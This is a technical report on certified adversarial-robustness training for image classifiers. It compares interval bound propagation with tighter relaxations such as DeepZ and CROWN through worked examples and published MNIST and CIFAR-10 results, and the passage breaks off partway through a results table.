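# Do tighter certified bounds train more robust neural networks? Interval bound propagation compared with tighter relaxations

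## How certified upper bounds are computed and used in training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a neural network misclassify it. On images the change can be too faint for a person to see. Certified training is a family of methods for building networks that provably withstand such changes. Instead of lowering the network's loss on each training example, as ordinary training does, these methods lower an upper bound on the loss that any allowed change to the example could cause. Some bounds are loose but quick to compute, while others take more computation and are much closer to the true worst-case loss. The loosest bound in common use, interval bound propagation (IBP), has often given the highest provable accuracy, although one would expect tighter bounds to produce more robust networks.

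### The worst case, from below and from above

A classifier $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ turns an input $x$ into one score, or logit, per class, and predicts the class with the highest. The adversary may move each input coordinate by at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation radius, so the allowed inputs form a box $B_\epsilon(x)$ around $x$. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, researchers usually test radii from 0.1 to 0.4. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, 2/255 and 8/255 are the usual choices. Robust training is a min-max problem:

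$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the worst-case loss. For networks of ReLU units, which output $\max(0,x)$, finding it exactly is NP-complete and can be slow even for small networks. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) point out in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that Reluplex, an early exact solver, can take several hours on one input to a network of 300 neurons. Training would require solving such a problem for every example at every step, on far larger networks, so training methods replace the worst-case loss with something easier to compute.

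Adversarial training replaces the worst-case loss with a lower bound, the loss found by an attack. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts somewhere in the box, takes steps that raise the loss, pulls back any coordinate that has left the box, and repeats. The attack loss is the loss at the point where it stops. Because that point is one of the allowed inputs, the attack loss can never exceed the worst-case loss, but it can be much lower. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a handwritten "eight" that a small network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps and ten random restarts at $\epsilon=0.1$. An exhaustive search then found an image in the same box that the network classified as a "two".

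Certified training works from above, and the route runs through the logit differences. Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, depends on nothing else:

$$L(z,y)=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y} e^{\,z_i-z_y}\Big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $y$ is the true class. The loss rises whenever any difference $z_i-z_y$ rises. Suppose, then, that some procedure supplies numbers $\bar d_i$ with $z_i-z_y\le \bar d_i$ for every input in the box. Putting them into the formula gives

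$$\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\;\le\;\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y} e^{\,\bar d_i}\Big)$$

The right-hand side is the certified loss. An optimiser can differentiate it with respect to the weights and minimise it like any other loss. If every $\bar d_i$ is negative, these bounds also prove that the network does not assign any input in the box to another class.

The certified loss can exceed the true worst-case loss for two reasons. First, each $\bar d_i$ may exceed the maximum of the difference it bounds. Second, the sum treats these maxima as if a single input attained them all, which is usually false with three or more classes. Tighter relaxations address only the first problem.

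Actual training runs dilute the certified loss somewhat. Gowal and colleagues, a group at DeepMind, minimise

$$\kappa\,L_{\text{natural}}+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{certified}}$$

They start from $\kappa=1$, which is ordinary training, and gradually lower it, to one half in most of their experiments. They also raise $\epsilon$ slowly from zero to its target, and report that this slow increase is necessary for training. A method's score therefore depends on these schedules as well as on its bound.

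### Five ways to bound a network

A relaxation replaces the set of outputs a layer can produce with a simpler set that contains it. The networks here alternate affine layers, which compute $Wx+b$, with ReLU layers. A ReLU whose input has lower bound $l$ and upper bound $u$ is linear over the whole box if $l\ge 0$, where it passes its input through unchanged, or if $u\le 0$, where it outputs zero. If $l<0<u$, the ReLU is called unstable and must be approximated.

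IBP keeps two numbers per neuron and nothing else. At an affine layer it converts the bounds into a centre $\mu=(u+l)/2$ and a radius $r=(u-l)/2$, and then computes

$$\mu' = W\mu+b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r,\qquad [\,l',u'\,]=[\,\mu'-r',\;\mu'+r'\,]$$

where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. At a ReLU layer it simply applies the ReLU to both ends, giving $[\max(0,l),\max(0,u)]$. The absolute value is there because each output neuron moves furthest when every input moves in the direction that its weight favours. For one neuron that is exactly right. But two neurons in the same layer may need the same input to move in opposite directions, and the next layer will combine their extremes as though both could happen at once.

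Gowal and colleagues remove one instance of this error without extra computation by merging the final affine layer with the subtraction $z_i-z_y$. Suppose a hidden unit $h$ lies in $[0,2]$, the true class has logit $h$ and the rival class has logit $h-1$, so the rival always trails by 1. Bounding the logits separately gives at most 1 for the rival and at least 0 for the true class, so the upper bound on the difference is $+1$ and the proof fails. Subtracting first cancels $h$ and leaves $-1$. Gowal and colleagues find that merging the two steps gives a small but consistent improvement.

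The other relaxations apply that kind of cancellation backward through the whole network, using a procedure called backsubstitution. Each neuron has numerical bounds, as well as linear lower and upper bounds in terms of the previous layer's neurons. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025), a paper on running such methods efficiently, represents these bounds as a tuple of two numbers and two linear expressions. At an affine layer, both expressions are the layer's formula, so no precision is lost there. The procedure computes a numerical upper bound on a neuron as follows.

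1. Start from the neuron's upper expression.
2. Replace every neuron in it with that neuron's own upper expression if its coefficient is positive, and with its lower expression if its coefficient is negative.
3. Collect terms and repeat, one layer further back each time, until only the network's inputs remain.
4. The result has the form $p\cdot x'+q$. Its maximum over the box is $p\cdot x+q+\epsilon\sum_k|p_k|$.

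For a lower bound, the signs swap. The precision comes from step 3, because terms in the same input can cancel before absolute values are taken.

The methods differ in the pair of expressions they use for an unstable ReLU and in where they get $l$ and $u$. In the table, $\lambda = u/(u-l)$ is the slope of the straight line from the ReLU's value at $l$ to its value at $u$.

| Relaxation | Below an unstable ReLU$(x)$ | Above it | Source of $l$ and $u$ |
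|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (Box) | $0$ | $u$ | interval arithmetic |
| hBox | $0$ | $u$ | backsubstitution |
| DeepZ | $\lambda x$ | $\lambda x-\lambda l$ | backsubstitution |
| CROWN (DeepPoly) | $0$ if $-l\ge u$, otherwise $x$ | $\lambda x-\lambda l$ | backsubstitution |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | as CROWN | as CROWN | interval arithmetic for hidden layers, one backsubstitution for the output |

The formulas follow the common framework in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021). hBox, also called symbolic intervals, treats unstable units as crudely as IBP does but handles affine layers and stable units exactly. DeepZ, from *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018), encloses an unstable unit between two parallel lines. It coincides with methods other groups published under other names, including Fast-Lin and Wong and Kolter's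 convex adversarial polytope (CAP).

CROWN (Zhang and colleagues, 2018) and DeepPoly, introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), are mathematically the same relaxation. It keeps DeepZ's upper line but gives the lower line its own slope, either 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the two lines. The resulting triangle has area $\tfrac12(u+|l|)\min(u,|l|)$, which is never larger than the area of DeepZ's parallelogram, $u|l|$. Zhang and colleagues found that choosing the slope this way gave certified radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's.

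All this precision costs computing time. IBP takes about as long as two forward passes. CROWN has to run a separate backsubstitution for every hidden neuron, and for a network with $L$ layers of $n$ neurons that takes roughly $Ln$ times as long as a forward pass, according to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. Their answer was CROWN-IBP, which fills in the hidden layers' bounds by interval arithmetic and backsubstitutes only from the output. The extra cost is then a factor of the number of classes. (The "(R)" is a label that Jovanović and colleagues use for this relaxation on its own. The training method called CROWN-IBP usually starts with it and shifts gradually to plain IBP bounds.)

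Training with tighter relaxations takes more time and memory than training with IBP. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues found that one pass over the data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training, and two minutes with CAP, even using an approximation that speeds CAP up. Jovanović and colleagues could not train their CIFAR-10 network with CROWN because they did not have enough memory.

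### One small network by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each in $[-1,1]$. Its hidden units are $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, and its output is their sum. The output equals the largest of $0$, $a+b$, $a-b$ and $2a$, so its exact range is $[0,2]$.

IBP first computes that $a+b$ and $a-b$ both lie in $[-2,2]$, and the ReLUs then give $[0,2]$ for each unit. These intervals are correct, but adding them gives $[0,4]$, and the output can't reach 4 because the first unit would need $b=1$ and the second would need $b=-1$. The error enters at this final addition because IBP doesn't track that the two units share an input.

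For DeepZ, both ReLUs are unstable with $l=-2$ and $u=2$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and each unit lies between $\tfrac12 x$ and $\tfrac12 x+1$. Backsubstituting the upper expressions gives

$$\tfrac12(a+b)+1+\tfrac12(a-b)+1 = a+2\le 3$$

The $b$ terms have cancelled. The lower expressions add up to $\tfrac12(a+b)+\tfrac12(a-b)=a$, which can be as low as $-1$. DeepZ's bounds are therefore $[-1,3]$, as Jovanović and colleagues calculate for this network.

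CROWN uses the same upper lines, so its upper bound is also 3. For the lower lines, both units are exactly tied at $-l=u=2$, and the rule in the table picks the line 0 for both, which gives $[0,3]$. If it picked the line $x$ instead, the lower expressions would add up to $2a$, which has a minimum of $-2$. In a worked example with the same inputs and hidden ranges, *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses the line $x$ at the tie and still gets $[0,3]$, because it computes a numerical bound at every layer on the way back and keeps the best one, and at the hidden layer both units are at least 0. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes the same layer-by-layer candidate bounds. Different implementations of "CROWN" can therefore compute slightly different bounds.

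CROWN-IBP (R) gives the same bound as CROWN on this network because interval arithmetic is exact for the first affine layer. The two methods differ only when a network has a second hidden layer. hBox gives the same bound as IBP because both units are unstable.

Adding the same constant $c$ inside both ReLUs changes the picture more than one might expect.

| | $c=0$ | $c=\tfrac12$ | $c=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
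| Exact range | $[0,\,2]$ | $[0,\,3]$ | $[2,\,6]$ |
| CROWN | $[0,\,3]$ | $[-1,\,3.75]$ | $[2,\,6]$ |
| DeepZ | $[-1,\,3]$ | $[-0.625,\,3.75]$ | $[2,\,6]$ |
| hBox | $[0,\,4]$ | $[0,\,5]$ | $[2,\,6]$ |
| IBP | $[0,\,4]$ | $[0,\,5]$ | $[0,\,8]$ |

At $c=2$ both units are always on, the network is linear over the box, and every method except IBP becomes exact. At $c=0$ DeepZ and IBP each win on one side. If the task is to prove that the output stays below 3.5, DeepZ succeeds and IBP fails; if the task is to prove that it stays above $-0.5$, IBP succeeds and DeepZ fails. Neither interval contains the other. At $c=\tfrac12$ even CROWN and DeepZ trade places on the lower side, although CROWN's triangles have the smaller area. (With the layer-by-layer bookkeeping, CROWN's $-1$ would become 0.)

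Provable orderings of tightness are rare. hBox is always at least as tight as IBP, because the two treat unstable and dead units alike, and where a unit is always on, hBox keeps an equality while IBP keeps only an interval. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) states that among hBox, CROWN-IBP and DeepPoly, only hBox has a strict ordering against IBP. When a paper calls CROWN or DeepZ "tighter than IBP", it means that their bounds were usually tighter on the networks tested.

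### Three things called "tight"

That empirical ranking is the first of three properties called "tightness", and people regularly switch between them when arguing about certified training.

Tightness is how closely a relaxation bounds a fixed network. To measure it, Jovanović and colleagues take one trained network, try to certify the test images at 100 radii, plot the percentage certified against the radius, and compute the area under the curve. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network, with radii up to 0.07, a relaxation that certified every image at every radius would score 7. IBP scores 0.73, hBox 1.76, CROWN-IBP (R) 2.15, DeepZ 3.00 and CROWN 3.36. Across eight networks, CROWN is always first, DeepZ second and IBP last, but the order of hBox and CROWN-IBP (R) is reversed on three of them.

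Those eight networks had ordinary or adversarial training, not certified training. The ranking no longer holds on networks trained with IBP. In the CROWN-IBP paper, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with IBP and verified them with three relaxations. The figures are verified errors, the share of test images without a proof of robustness.

| Setting | IBP | CROWN | CAP (DeepZ) |
|---|---|---|---|
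| MNIST, $\epsilon=0.1$ | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| MNIST, $\epsilon=0.3$ | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| CIFAR-10, $\epsilon=2/255$ | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10, $\epsilon=8/255$ | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

At $\epsilon=0.3$ the "loosest" relaxation proves about nine images in ten, and DeepZ proves almost none. Jovanović and colleagues found the same thing on an MNIST network of their own: 86.8% certified with IBP, 46.7% with CROWN and 12.4% with DeepZ. (Their table prints the last two the other way round, but its columns match the scores in the rest of the paper only if the two headings are swapped.)

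The pattern makes sense if tightness depends on the network as well as the relaxation. If the hidden units of the small example are changed to $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$, they share no input and can both reach their maximum at once. IBP then gives the exact range, $[0,2]$, while DeepZ gives $[-1,2]$. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) define propagation tightness, $\tau$, as the width of the smallest possible output box divided by the width of the IBP box. The original example has $\tau=\tfrac12$ and the modified one has $\tau=1$. They note that Shi and colleagues (2021) had used "tightness" to mean the width of the IBP box itself, which shrinks if the weights are scaled down, while $\tau$ does not change.

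Training with IBP can produce networks on which IBP is nearly exact. Gowal and colleagues checked their IBP-trained networks with both IBP and a near-exact solver. On MNIST at $\epsilon=0.3$, IBP left 8.21% of test images unproved and the solver left 8.05%. IBP is not a tight relaxation in general, but its looseness on ordinary networks need not persist throughout training.

The last property is how close the training loss comes to the true worst-case loss. A loss can be close without being an upper bound. In the original example, running IBP on a box half as wide, with $a$ and $b$ in $[-\tfrac12,\tfrac12]$, gives $[0,2]$. Its upper end happens to equal the true maximum over the full box, where IBP on the full box gives 4. On the modified network, the half-width box gives 1, but the true maximum is 2. The smaller box therefore gave a better estimate in one case and an underestimate in the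 other, and neither result is a proven bound for the full box. A loss is sound if it is always an upper bound, so this one is unsound. Mao and colleagues describe a family of successful training methods that propagate small boxes in roughly this way, around points that an attack selects, and they characterise the resulting losses as unsound but generally more precise.

These three properties can vary independently. A method may train with the loosest relaxation, use a loss that is not a bound, and still produce a network on which that relaxation is almost exact. The question "Do tighter bounds train more robust networks?" is primarily about the tightness of the relaxation, but people often answer it with evidence about the other two properties.

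### Measuring the result

Papers report three accuracies. Natural accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly without perturbation. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under an attack, usually PGD. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves the classification correct throughout the box. The true robust accuracy, which researchers usually cannot compute, lies between the certified and adversarial accuracies.

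Certified and adversarial accuracy sometimes give a narrow range for a network's true robust accuracy. The MNIST network that Jovanović and colleagues trained with IBP had a natural accuracy of 95.9%, an adversarial accuracy of 89.7% and a certified accuracy of 86.8% at $\epsilon=0.3$, so at most three points remain in doubt. Their adversarially trained network of the same shape had 98.2% natural and 91.0% adversarial accuracy, but the most successful of the five relaxations certified only 11.9%. That network may be as robust as the attack suggests, but we can't tell from these numbers, because certified accuracy can be low either when a network is fragile or when it is hard to analyse.

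A complete verifier narrows the gap, and with enough time it settles every case. It typically uses branch and bound, which picks an unstable ReLU, splits the inputs into those for which it is on and those for which it is off, bounds each half, and splits again where the bound is still too weak. In the small example, two splits give four regions. The output is $2a$ where both units are on, $a+b$ or $a-b$ where only one is, and $0$ where neither is, and the maximum over all four is 2. The bounds within each region come from the same sort of relaxation as before, so tighter relaxations mean fewer splits. With $k$ unstable units there may be $2^k$ regions, so even complete verifiers run under a time limit.

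Gowal and colleagues gave their mixed-integer programming solver ten minutes per image. If it ran out of time, they tried a linear-programming relaxation, and if that also failed, they counted the image as vulnerable. On a small network trained with Wong and Kolter's approach, the solver timed out on 58 of 10,000 MNIST test images at $\epsilon=0.3$. They could not report a useful verified figure for their adversarially trained networks within the limits.

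The verifier need not use the same relaxation as training, because a certificate depends only on the final weights and the soundness of the verifier. Unsound training losses are legitimate for the same reason. Training needs a bound that is differentiable and fast enough to recompute at every step, whereas verification runs once per test image and can take minutes. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) measure certified accuracy with a complete verifier and use faster incomplete bounds as a proxy only while tuning hyperparameters.

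Jovanović and colleagues instead certify each network with the relaxation used to train it, because they want to study training with a single relaxation and, they say, this pairing is usually the best of their five. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means their certified accuracies reflect both how robust a network is and how easy its robustness is to prove.

Changing the verifier can move a score by as much as a new training method. For the IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network of Gowal and colleagues at $\epsilon=2/255$, IBP leaves 55.88% of test images unproved and the solver leaves 49.98%, a difference of almost six points with the same weights. When Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN-IBP with this network, they quoted the 55.88% because their own figures also came from fast incomplete bounds, and using the solver's number would have biased the comparison.

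## Comparisons between published training methods, 2018 to 2021

The puzzle arose from a series of papers that each proposed a training method and compared its scores with those of earlier methods. The papers give error rates, which this report converts to certified accuracies.

### Convex polytopes and DiffAI

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, replaced each unstable ReLU with the triangle between its two linear pieces and the straight line above them. With this relaxation, finding the smallest amount by which the true class's logit exceeds a rival's is a linear program. Solving one for every rival class of every image would take too long, so they used the dual program, where any feasible solution gives a valid bound. Computing such a bound takes a single backward pass through a network very similar to the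 one that computes gradients. In that pass, the slope of each unstable unit's lower line can be chosen freely. Wong and Kolter set it equal to the upper line's slope, which keeps the pass linear but makes the relaxation as loose as DeepZ's.

Wong and Kolter used this bound to train a small convolutional network on MNIST and certified more than 94.2% of test images at $\epsilon=0.1$. A method based on semidefinite programming had certified 65%, but it could handle only fully connected networks with two layers. On networks that small, Wong and Kolter still had higher certified accuracy but lower natural accuracy. Some of the 29-point gap therefore came from the network rather than the bound.

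Wong, Kolter and two co-authors sped up training in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) by estimating parts of the bound from random projections. On MNIST, ten projections gave about the same test error as the exact bound, and each pass over the data took under a minute for a network that had previously taken hours to train. Gowal and colleagues quote certified accuracies from this work of 96.33% on MNIST at $\epsilon=0.1$, and of 53.89% at 2/255 and 21.78% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

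*Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) applies a technique from program analysis to training. Abstract interpretation proves facts about a program by running it on sets of values instead of single values. The paper's system, DiffAI, makes this process differentiable so that it can be used to train a network. DiffAI supports several kinds of set, including zonotopes (which DeepZ propagates), the hybrid behind hBox, and plain intervals, so interval training predates the paper that made it famous.

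DiffAI's scores are hard to compare with IBP's. Gowal and colleagues left them out of their main table because the two groups normalised images differently and so used different radii. They say they checked with the DiffAI team and that IBP's results were significantly better. But in the CROWN-IBP paper, Zhang and colleagues list DiffAI at 52.2% certified on CIFAR-10 under the heading 2/255, above Gowal's IBP network at 44.12%, so a reader of that table alone would conclude that DiffAI did better.

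### The interval recipe

In late 2018, Gowal and colleagues argued that tighter relaxations were unnecessary because a network can adapt to interval bounds during training. They made the same argument in the conference version, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (2019). Most of their contribution was a training procedure.

1. For 2,000 steps, train normally, with $\epsilon=0$ and all the weight on the natural loss ($\kappa=1$).
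2. Over the next 10,000 steps, raise $\epsilon$ in a straight line to the training radius, and lower $\kappa$ in a straight line to its final value. They tried final values of 0 and ½ and kept the better result.
3. Hold both fixed for the rest of the 60,000 steps. The learning rate drops tenfold at steps 15,000 and 25,000.

The training radius can be larger than the test radius. "On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models" (2018) reports that the best MNIST networks for $\epsilon=0.2$ and $0.3$ were trained at 0.4, and that the training radius on CIFAR-10 was 10% larger than the test radius. CIFAR-10 also needed a much longer schedule than MNIST. Training took 100,000 steps, or 3,200 epochs, on 32 TPU cores. The first 5,000 steps were normal training, and the radius increased gradually over the next 50,000.

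Interval widths can explode as they pass through a large network, so starting with a small box and gradually enlarging it keeps the loss informative while the weights adjust. When Gowal and colleagues removed this gradual increase on MNIST at $\epsilon=0.4$, no network trained successfully, and the best accuracy was 11.35%, the same as answering "one" for every test image.

They also retrained Wong and Kolter's method (CAP), using its authors' schedule, and checked all the networks with the solver cascade described earlier.

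| Setting | CAP certified | IBP certified | CAP natural | IBP natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.99% | 97.77% | 98.92% | 98.94% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 92.73% | 95.52% | 96.78% | 98.34% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 73.08% | 91.95% | 86.48% | 98.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 50.04% | 50.02% | 63.99% | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.79% | 32.04% | 28.97% | 49.49% |

IBP, the looser bound, leads by 19 points on MNIST at radius 0.3 and by 11 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The lead almost disappears at small radii, and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 the published CAP score of 53.89% is higher than both entries in the table. The tie in the table at that radius also overstates IBP's performance, because Gowal and colleagues say that IBP needed a bigger network to be competitive there. Their largest network had 230,000 hidden units, but they could not scale CAP beyond the one with 47,000. They report that IBP also won at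 equal network size in the other settings.

### Starting tight and finishing loose

An appendix to Gowal's paper suggested using tighter relaxations in the first stages of training, when interval bounds are at their worst. CROWN-IBP does this. For each rival class it computes two lower bounds on the margin, the amount by which the true class leads, and averages them inside the loss:

$$\underline m=(1-\beta)\,\underline m_{\text{IBP}}+\beta\,\underline m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}$$

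A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is itself valid, so the loss stays sound. As $\epsilon$ increases, $\beta$ falls linearly from 1 to 0, after which the network trains on interval bounds alone. Zhang and colleagues found that the average difference between the two bounds was large at the start of the ramp and close to zero by the end. They interpret this to mean that IBP training has to start from weights for which IBP is loose and find weights for which it is tight, and that the tighter bound helps the network early in this process.

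"Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks" compares IBP and CROWN-IBP using the code and largest network from Gowal et al., with three schedules for $\kappa$. CROWN-IBP did better under all three. The table shows the best certified accuracy of each method.

| Setting | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.25% | 97.76% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 95.25% | 95.87% |
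| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.53% | 92.98% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.20% | 87.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.81% | 53.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.19% | 33.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 21.88% | 23.20% |

This comparison is fairly careful for the period. On MNIST, the two methods used different schedules at a training radius of 0.4, because the longer schedule that Zhang and colleagues chose for CROWN-IBP made IBP one or two points worse. But CROWN-IBP still certified 92.99% at $\epsilon=0.3$ on IBP's schedule, so the schedule can't explain its lead there. Zhang and colleagues also trained dozens of smaller networks with ramps of different lengths, and some IBP runs with a short ramp and no natural loss failed to converge.

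The largest gain, nine points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, came in the only setting where $\beta$ stayed at 1, so training never returned to interval bounds. Zhang and colleagues chose that value because CAP had already beaten IBP at this radius, and they say they did not tune it. The gain overstates the benefit because they verified the CROWN-IBP network with the tighter CROWN-IBP bound but the IBP network with IBP. An exact solver had raised the certified accuracy of Gowal's IBP network at this radius by almost six points. Still, the CROWN-IBP network's 53.97% from a quick bound is higher than the 50.02% that Gowal's network reached with the solver, so here a tighter bound throughout training coincided with a better result.

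COLT, which Mislav Balunović and Martin Vechev introduced in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (2020), strengthened the case for tight bounds at small radii. It trains a network in stages. At each stage it freezes the early layers, encloses their possible outputs in a zonotope, and runs an attack inside that zonotope to find a high-loss point on which to train the remaining layers. Like CAP, COLT did well on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and poorly at 8/255. However, COLT also changed the loss, which weakens its results as evidence about the relaxation. An attack inside a zonotope can miss the worst point, so the loss it returns is not an upper bound.

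### Repairing the start of interval training

CROWN-IBP dealt with IBP's bad start by borrowing a tighter bound. In 2021 Shi, Wang and colleagues, in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, kept the interval bound and changed the network's starting point. They asked how much wider the intervals become, on average, from one layer to the next in an untrained network. Let $w_i$ be the width at layer $i$, before its ReLU, and $n_i$ the number of inputs to each of its neurons. With random weights $W_i$ that are symmetric about zero, a ReLU halves the expected width, which gives

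$$\frac{\mathbb E[w_i]}{\mathbb E[w_{i-1}]}=\frac{n_i}{2}\,\mathbb E|W_i|$$

Under the common Xavier initialisation, this ratio is $\sqrt{n_i}/4$, so a layer with 32,768 inputs makes the intervals 45 times wider. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n_i$, which makes the ratio exactly 1.

"Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup" (2021) found that IBP training switches off too many units. Minimising the certified loss favours units that are always off, because their intervals have no width, but a network with many such units classifies badly. The paper therefore adds batch normalisation after every affine layer, which rescales the layer's values to a standard mean and variance. This also moves the centres of the intervals back towards zero, where fewer units are permanently off.

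Two penalties act during the warm-up only. The first keeps the intervals from widening again as the weights change:

$$\frac{1}{t\,m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\Big(0,\;t-\frac{w_0}{w_i}\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of hidden layers, the widths are averages over the current batch, $w_0$ is the width of the input box, and $t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the intervals can widen before the first penalty applies. At $t=\tfrac12$, it applies to a layer only when the layer's intervals are more than twice as wide as the input's. The second penalty applies when the units that are always on and those that are always off contribute very unequally to a layer's mean or variance.

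With these changes, Shi and colleagues reached 34.97% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in 160 passes over the data, while Gowal's and Zhang's networks had needed 3,200. Their accuracy was almost two percentage points above CROWN-IBP's, although they trained with the looser bound. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, they reached 17.64% at 1/255 in 80 passes.

### One relaxation, many scores

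By 2021 the literature held at least five certified accuracies for IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| IBP training run | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, without an added attack loss | 26.48% |
| Zhang and colleagues, $\kappa$ ending at ½ | 27.32% |
| Zhang and colleagues, $\kappa$ ending at 0 | 29.19% |
| Gowal and colleagues, with an added attack loss | 31.56% |
| Shi and colleagues | 34.97% |

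The first four results come from the same large architecture and the same interval verifier. Gowal's published recipe did not include the added attack loss; Zhang and colleagues learned of it by asking. The loss affects the most quoted comparison of the period, in which IBP, with both the added loss and the solver, beat CAP at this radius by 11 points. Without the loss, the solver certifies 27.09%, and the lead falls to about six points.

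CAP's certified accuracy on MNIST at $\epsilon=0.3$ also rose, from 56.90% as published to 73.08% in Gowal's rerun. Only the rerun used an exact solver for verification, and we can't tell from the two numbers how much of the 16-point gain came from verification and how much from training. Small details of the loss also affect the results. On Gowal's small MNIST network at $\epsilon=0.4$, using cross-entropy and merging the last layer into the bound improved certified accuracy by 5.15 points over a version with neither.

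These comparisons can show that a whole training recipe works, but not how much the relaxation contributed, because network size, training radius, schedule, verifier and tuning effort changed along with it. IBP's speed makes the problem worse. Gowal and colleagues say it let them train larger networks and tune more extensively, so a loose bound that is fast to compute could win on those advantages alone. Later benchmarks that retuned IBP and CROWN-IBP changed the scores again. The 19-point lead on MNIST at 0.3 is harder to attribute to tuning, particularly as IBP also won there on networks of equal size. The differences of one to four points between IBP and its successors at 8/255 are well within the range that the rest of the recipe can produce.

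### Early explanations

Zhang and colleagues proposed that CAP training goes wrong through over-regularisation, meaning that the tight bound pushes the weights to be too small. Smaller weights tighten the bounds, but they also leave the network less able to separate the classes. They trained a small MNIST network while raising $\epsilon$ from 0 to 0.3, and tracked the norm of its second layer, which measures how far that layer can stretch a box. Under CAP the norm never grew, and at about $\epsilon=0.2$ it began to shrink and the verified error began to rise. Under CROWN-IBP the norm kept growing, and the error did not rise much.

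The falling norm was measured in one layer of one small network, and it could as easily be a symptom of failed training as its cause. CROWN-IBP is also an odd control because it has mostly turned into IBP by the time $\epsilon$ is large. Zhang and colleagues call the idea a conjecture.

Zhang and colleagues also suspect that CAP training shrinks the weights because its bound is hard to optimise, and shrinking the weights is an easy way to tighten it. Interval propagation amounts to an ordinary forward pass through a ReLU network of the same depth, which takes the two corners $x-\epsilon$ and $x+\epsilon$ as inputs and outputs margins. Training with IBP is therefore ordinary training of that second network, which gradient descent is known to do well. CAP's dual network is more complicated, and it treats a unit differently depending on whether it is on, off or unstable, which introduces switches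 that have no useful gradient.

Jovanović and colleagues credit Balunović and Vechev with a similar view, that tighter relaxations create harder optimisation problems. If so, a tight bound could allow better solutions and still train worse networks, because gradient descent fails to find those solutions. None of these papers tested the idea by changing only the relaxation.

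## Controlled experiments that change only the relaxation

Jovanović and colleagues trained the same networks with IBP, hBox, CROWN-IBP (R), DeepZ and CROWN, using one relaxation throughout each run. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The networks were small: a five-layer dense network, a three-layer convolutional network, and a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10.

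On MNIST, Jovanović and colleagues used the same training procedure for all five relaxations. Training took 200 passes over the data, with the usual gradual increase in $\epsilon$ and shift from natural to certified loss. For each relaxation, they searched over the length of these phases, the final $\kappa$, the learning rate and its schedule, the strength of a penalty on large weights, and whether to merge the last layer into the bound. They also tried training radii from 0.1 to 0.4 and kept the best network for each test radius. The final settings therefore differ between relaxations, which is fairer than fixing them because settings chosen for IBP could handicap the others.

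### Results at large radii

The table repeats the earlier tightness scores for a convolutional MNIST network trained in the ordinary way. The other columns show certified accuracy after training, at $\epsilon=0.3$ for MNIST and FashionMNIST and $\epsilon=8/255$ for SVHN and CIFAR-10.

| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST, conv. | MNIST, dense | Fashion, conv. | Fashion, dense | SVHN, conv. | CIFAR-10, conv. |
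|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 74.0% | 52.0% | 40.4% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 57.0% | 47.1% | 39.6% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
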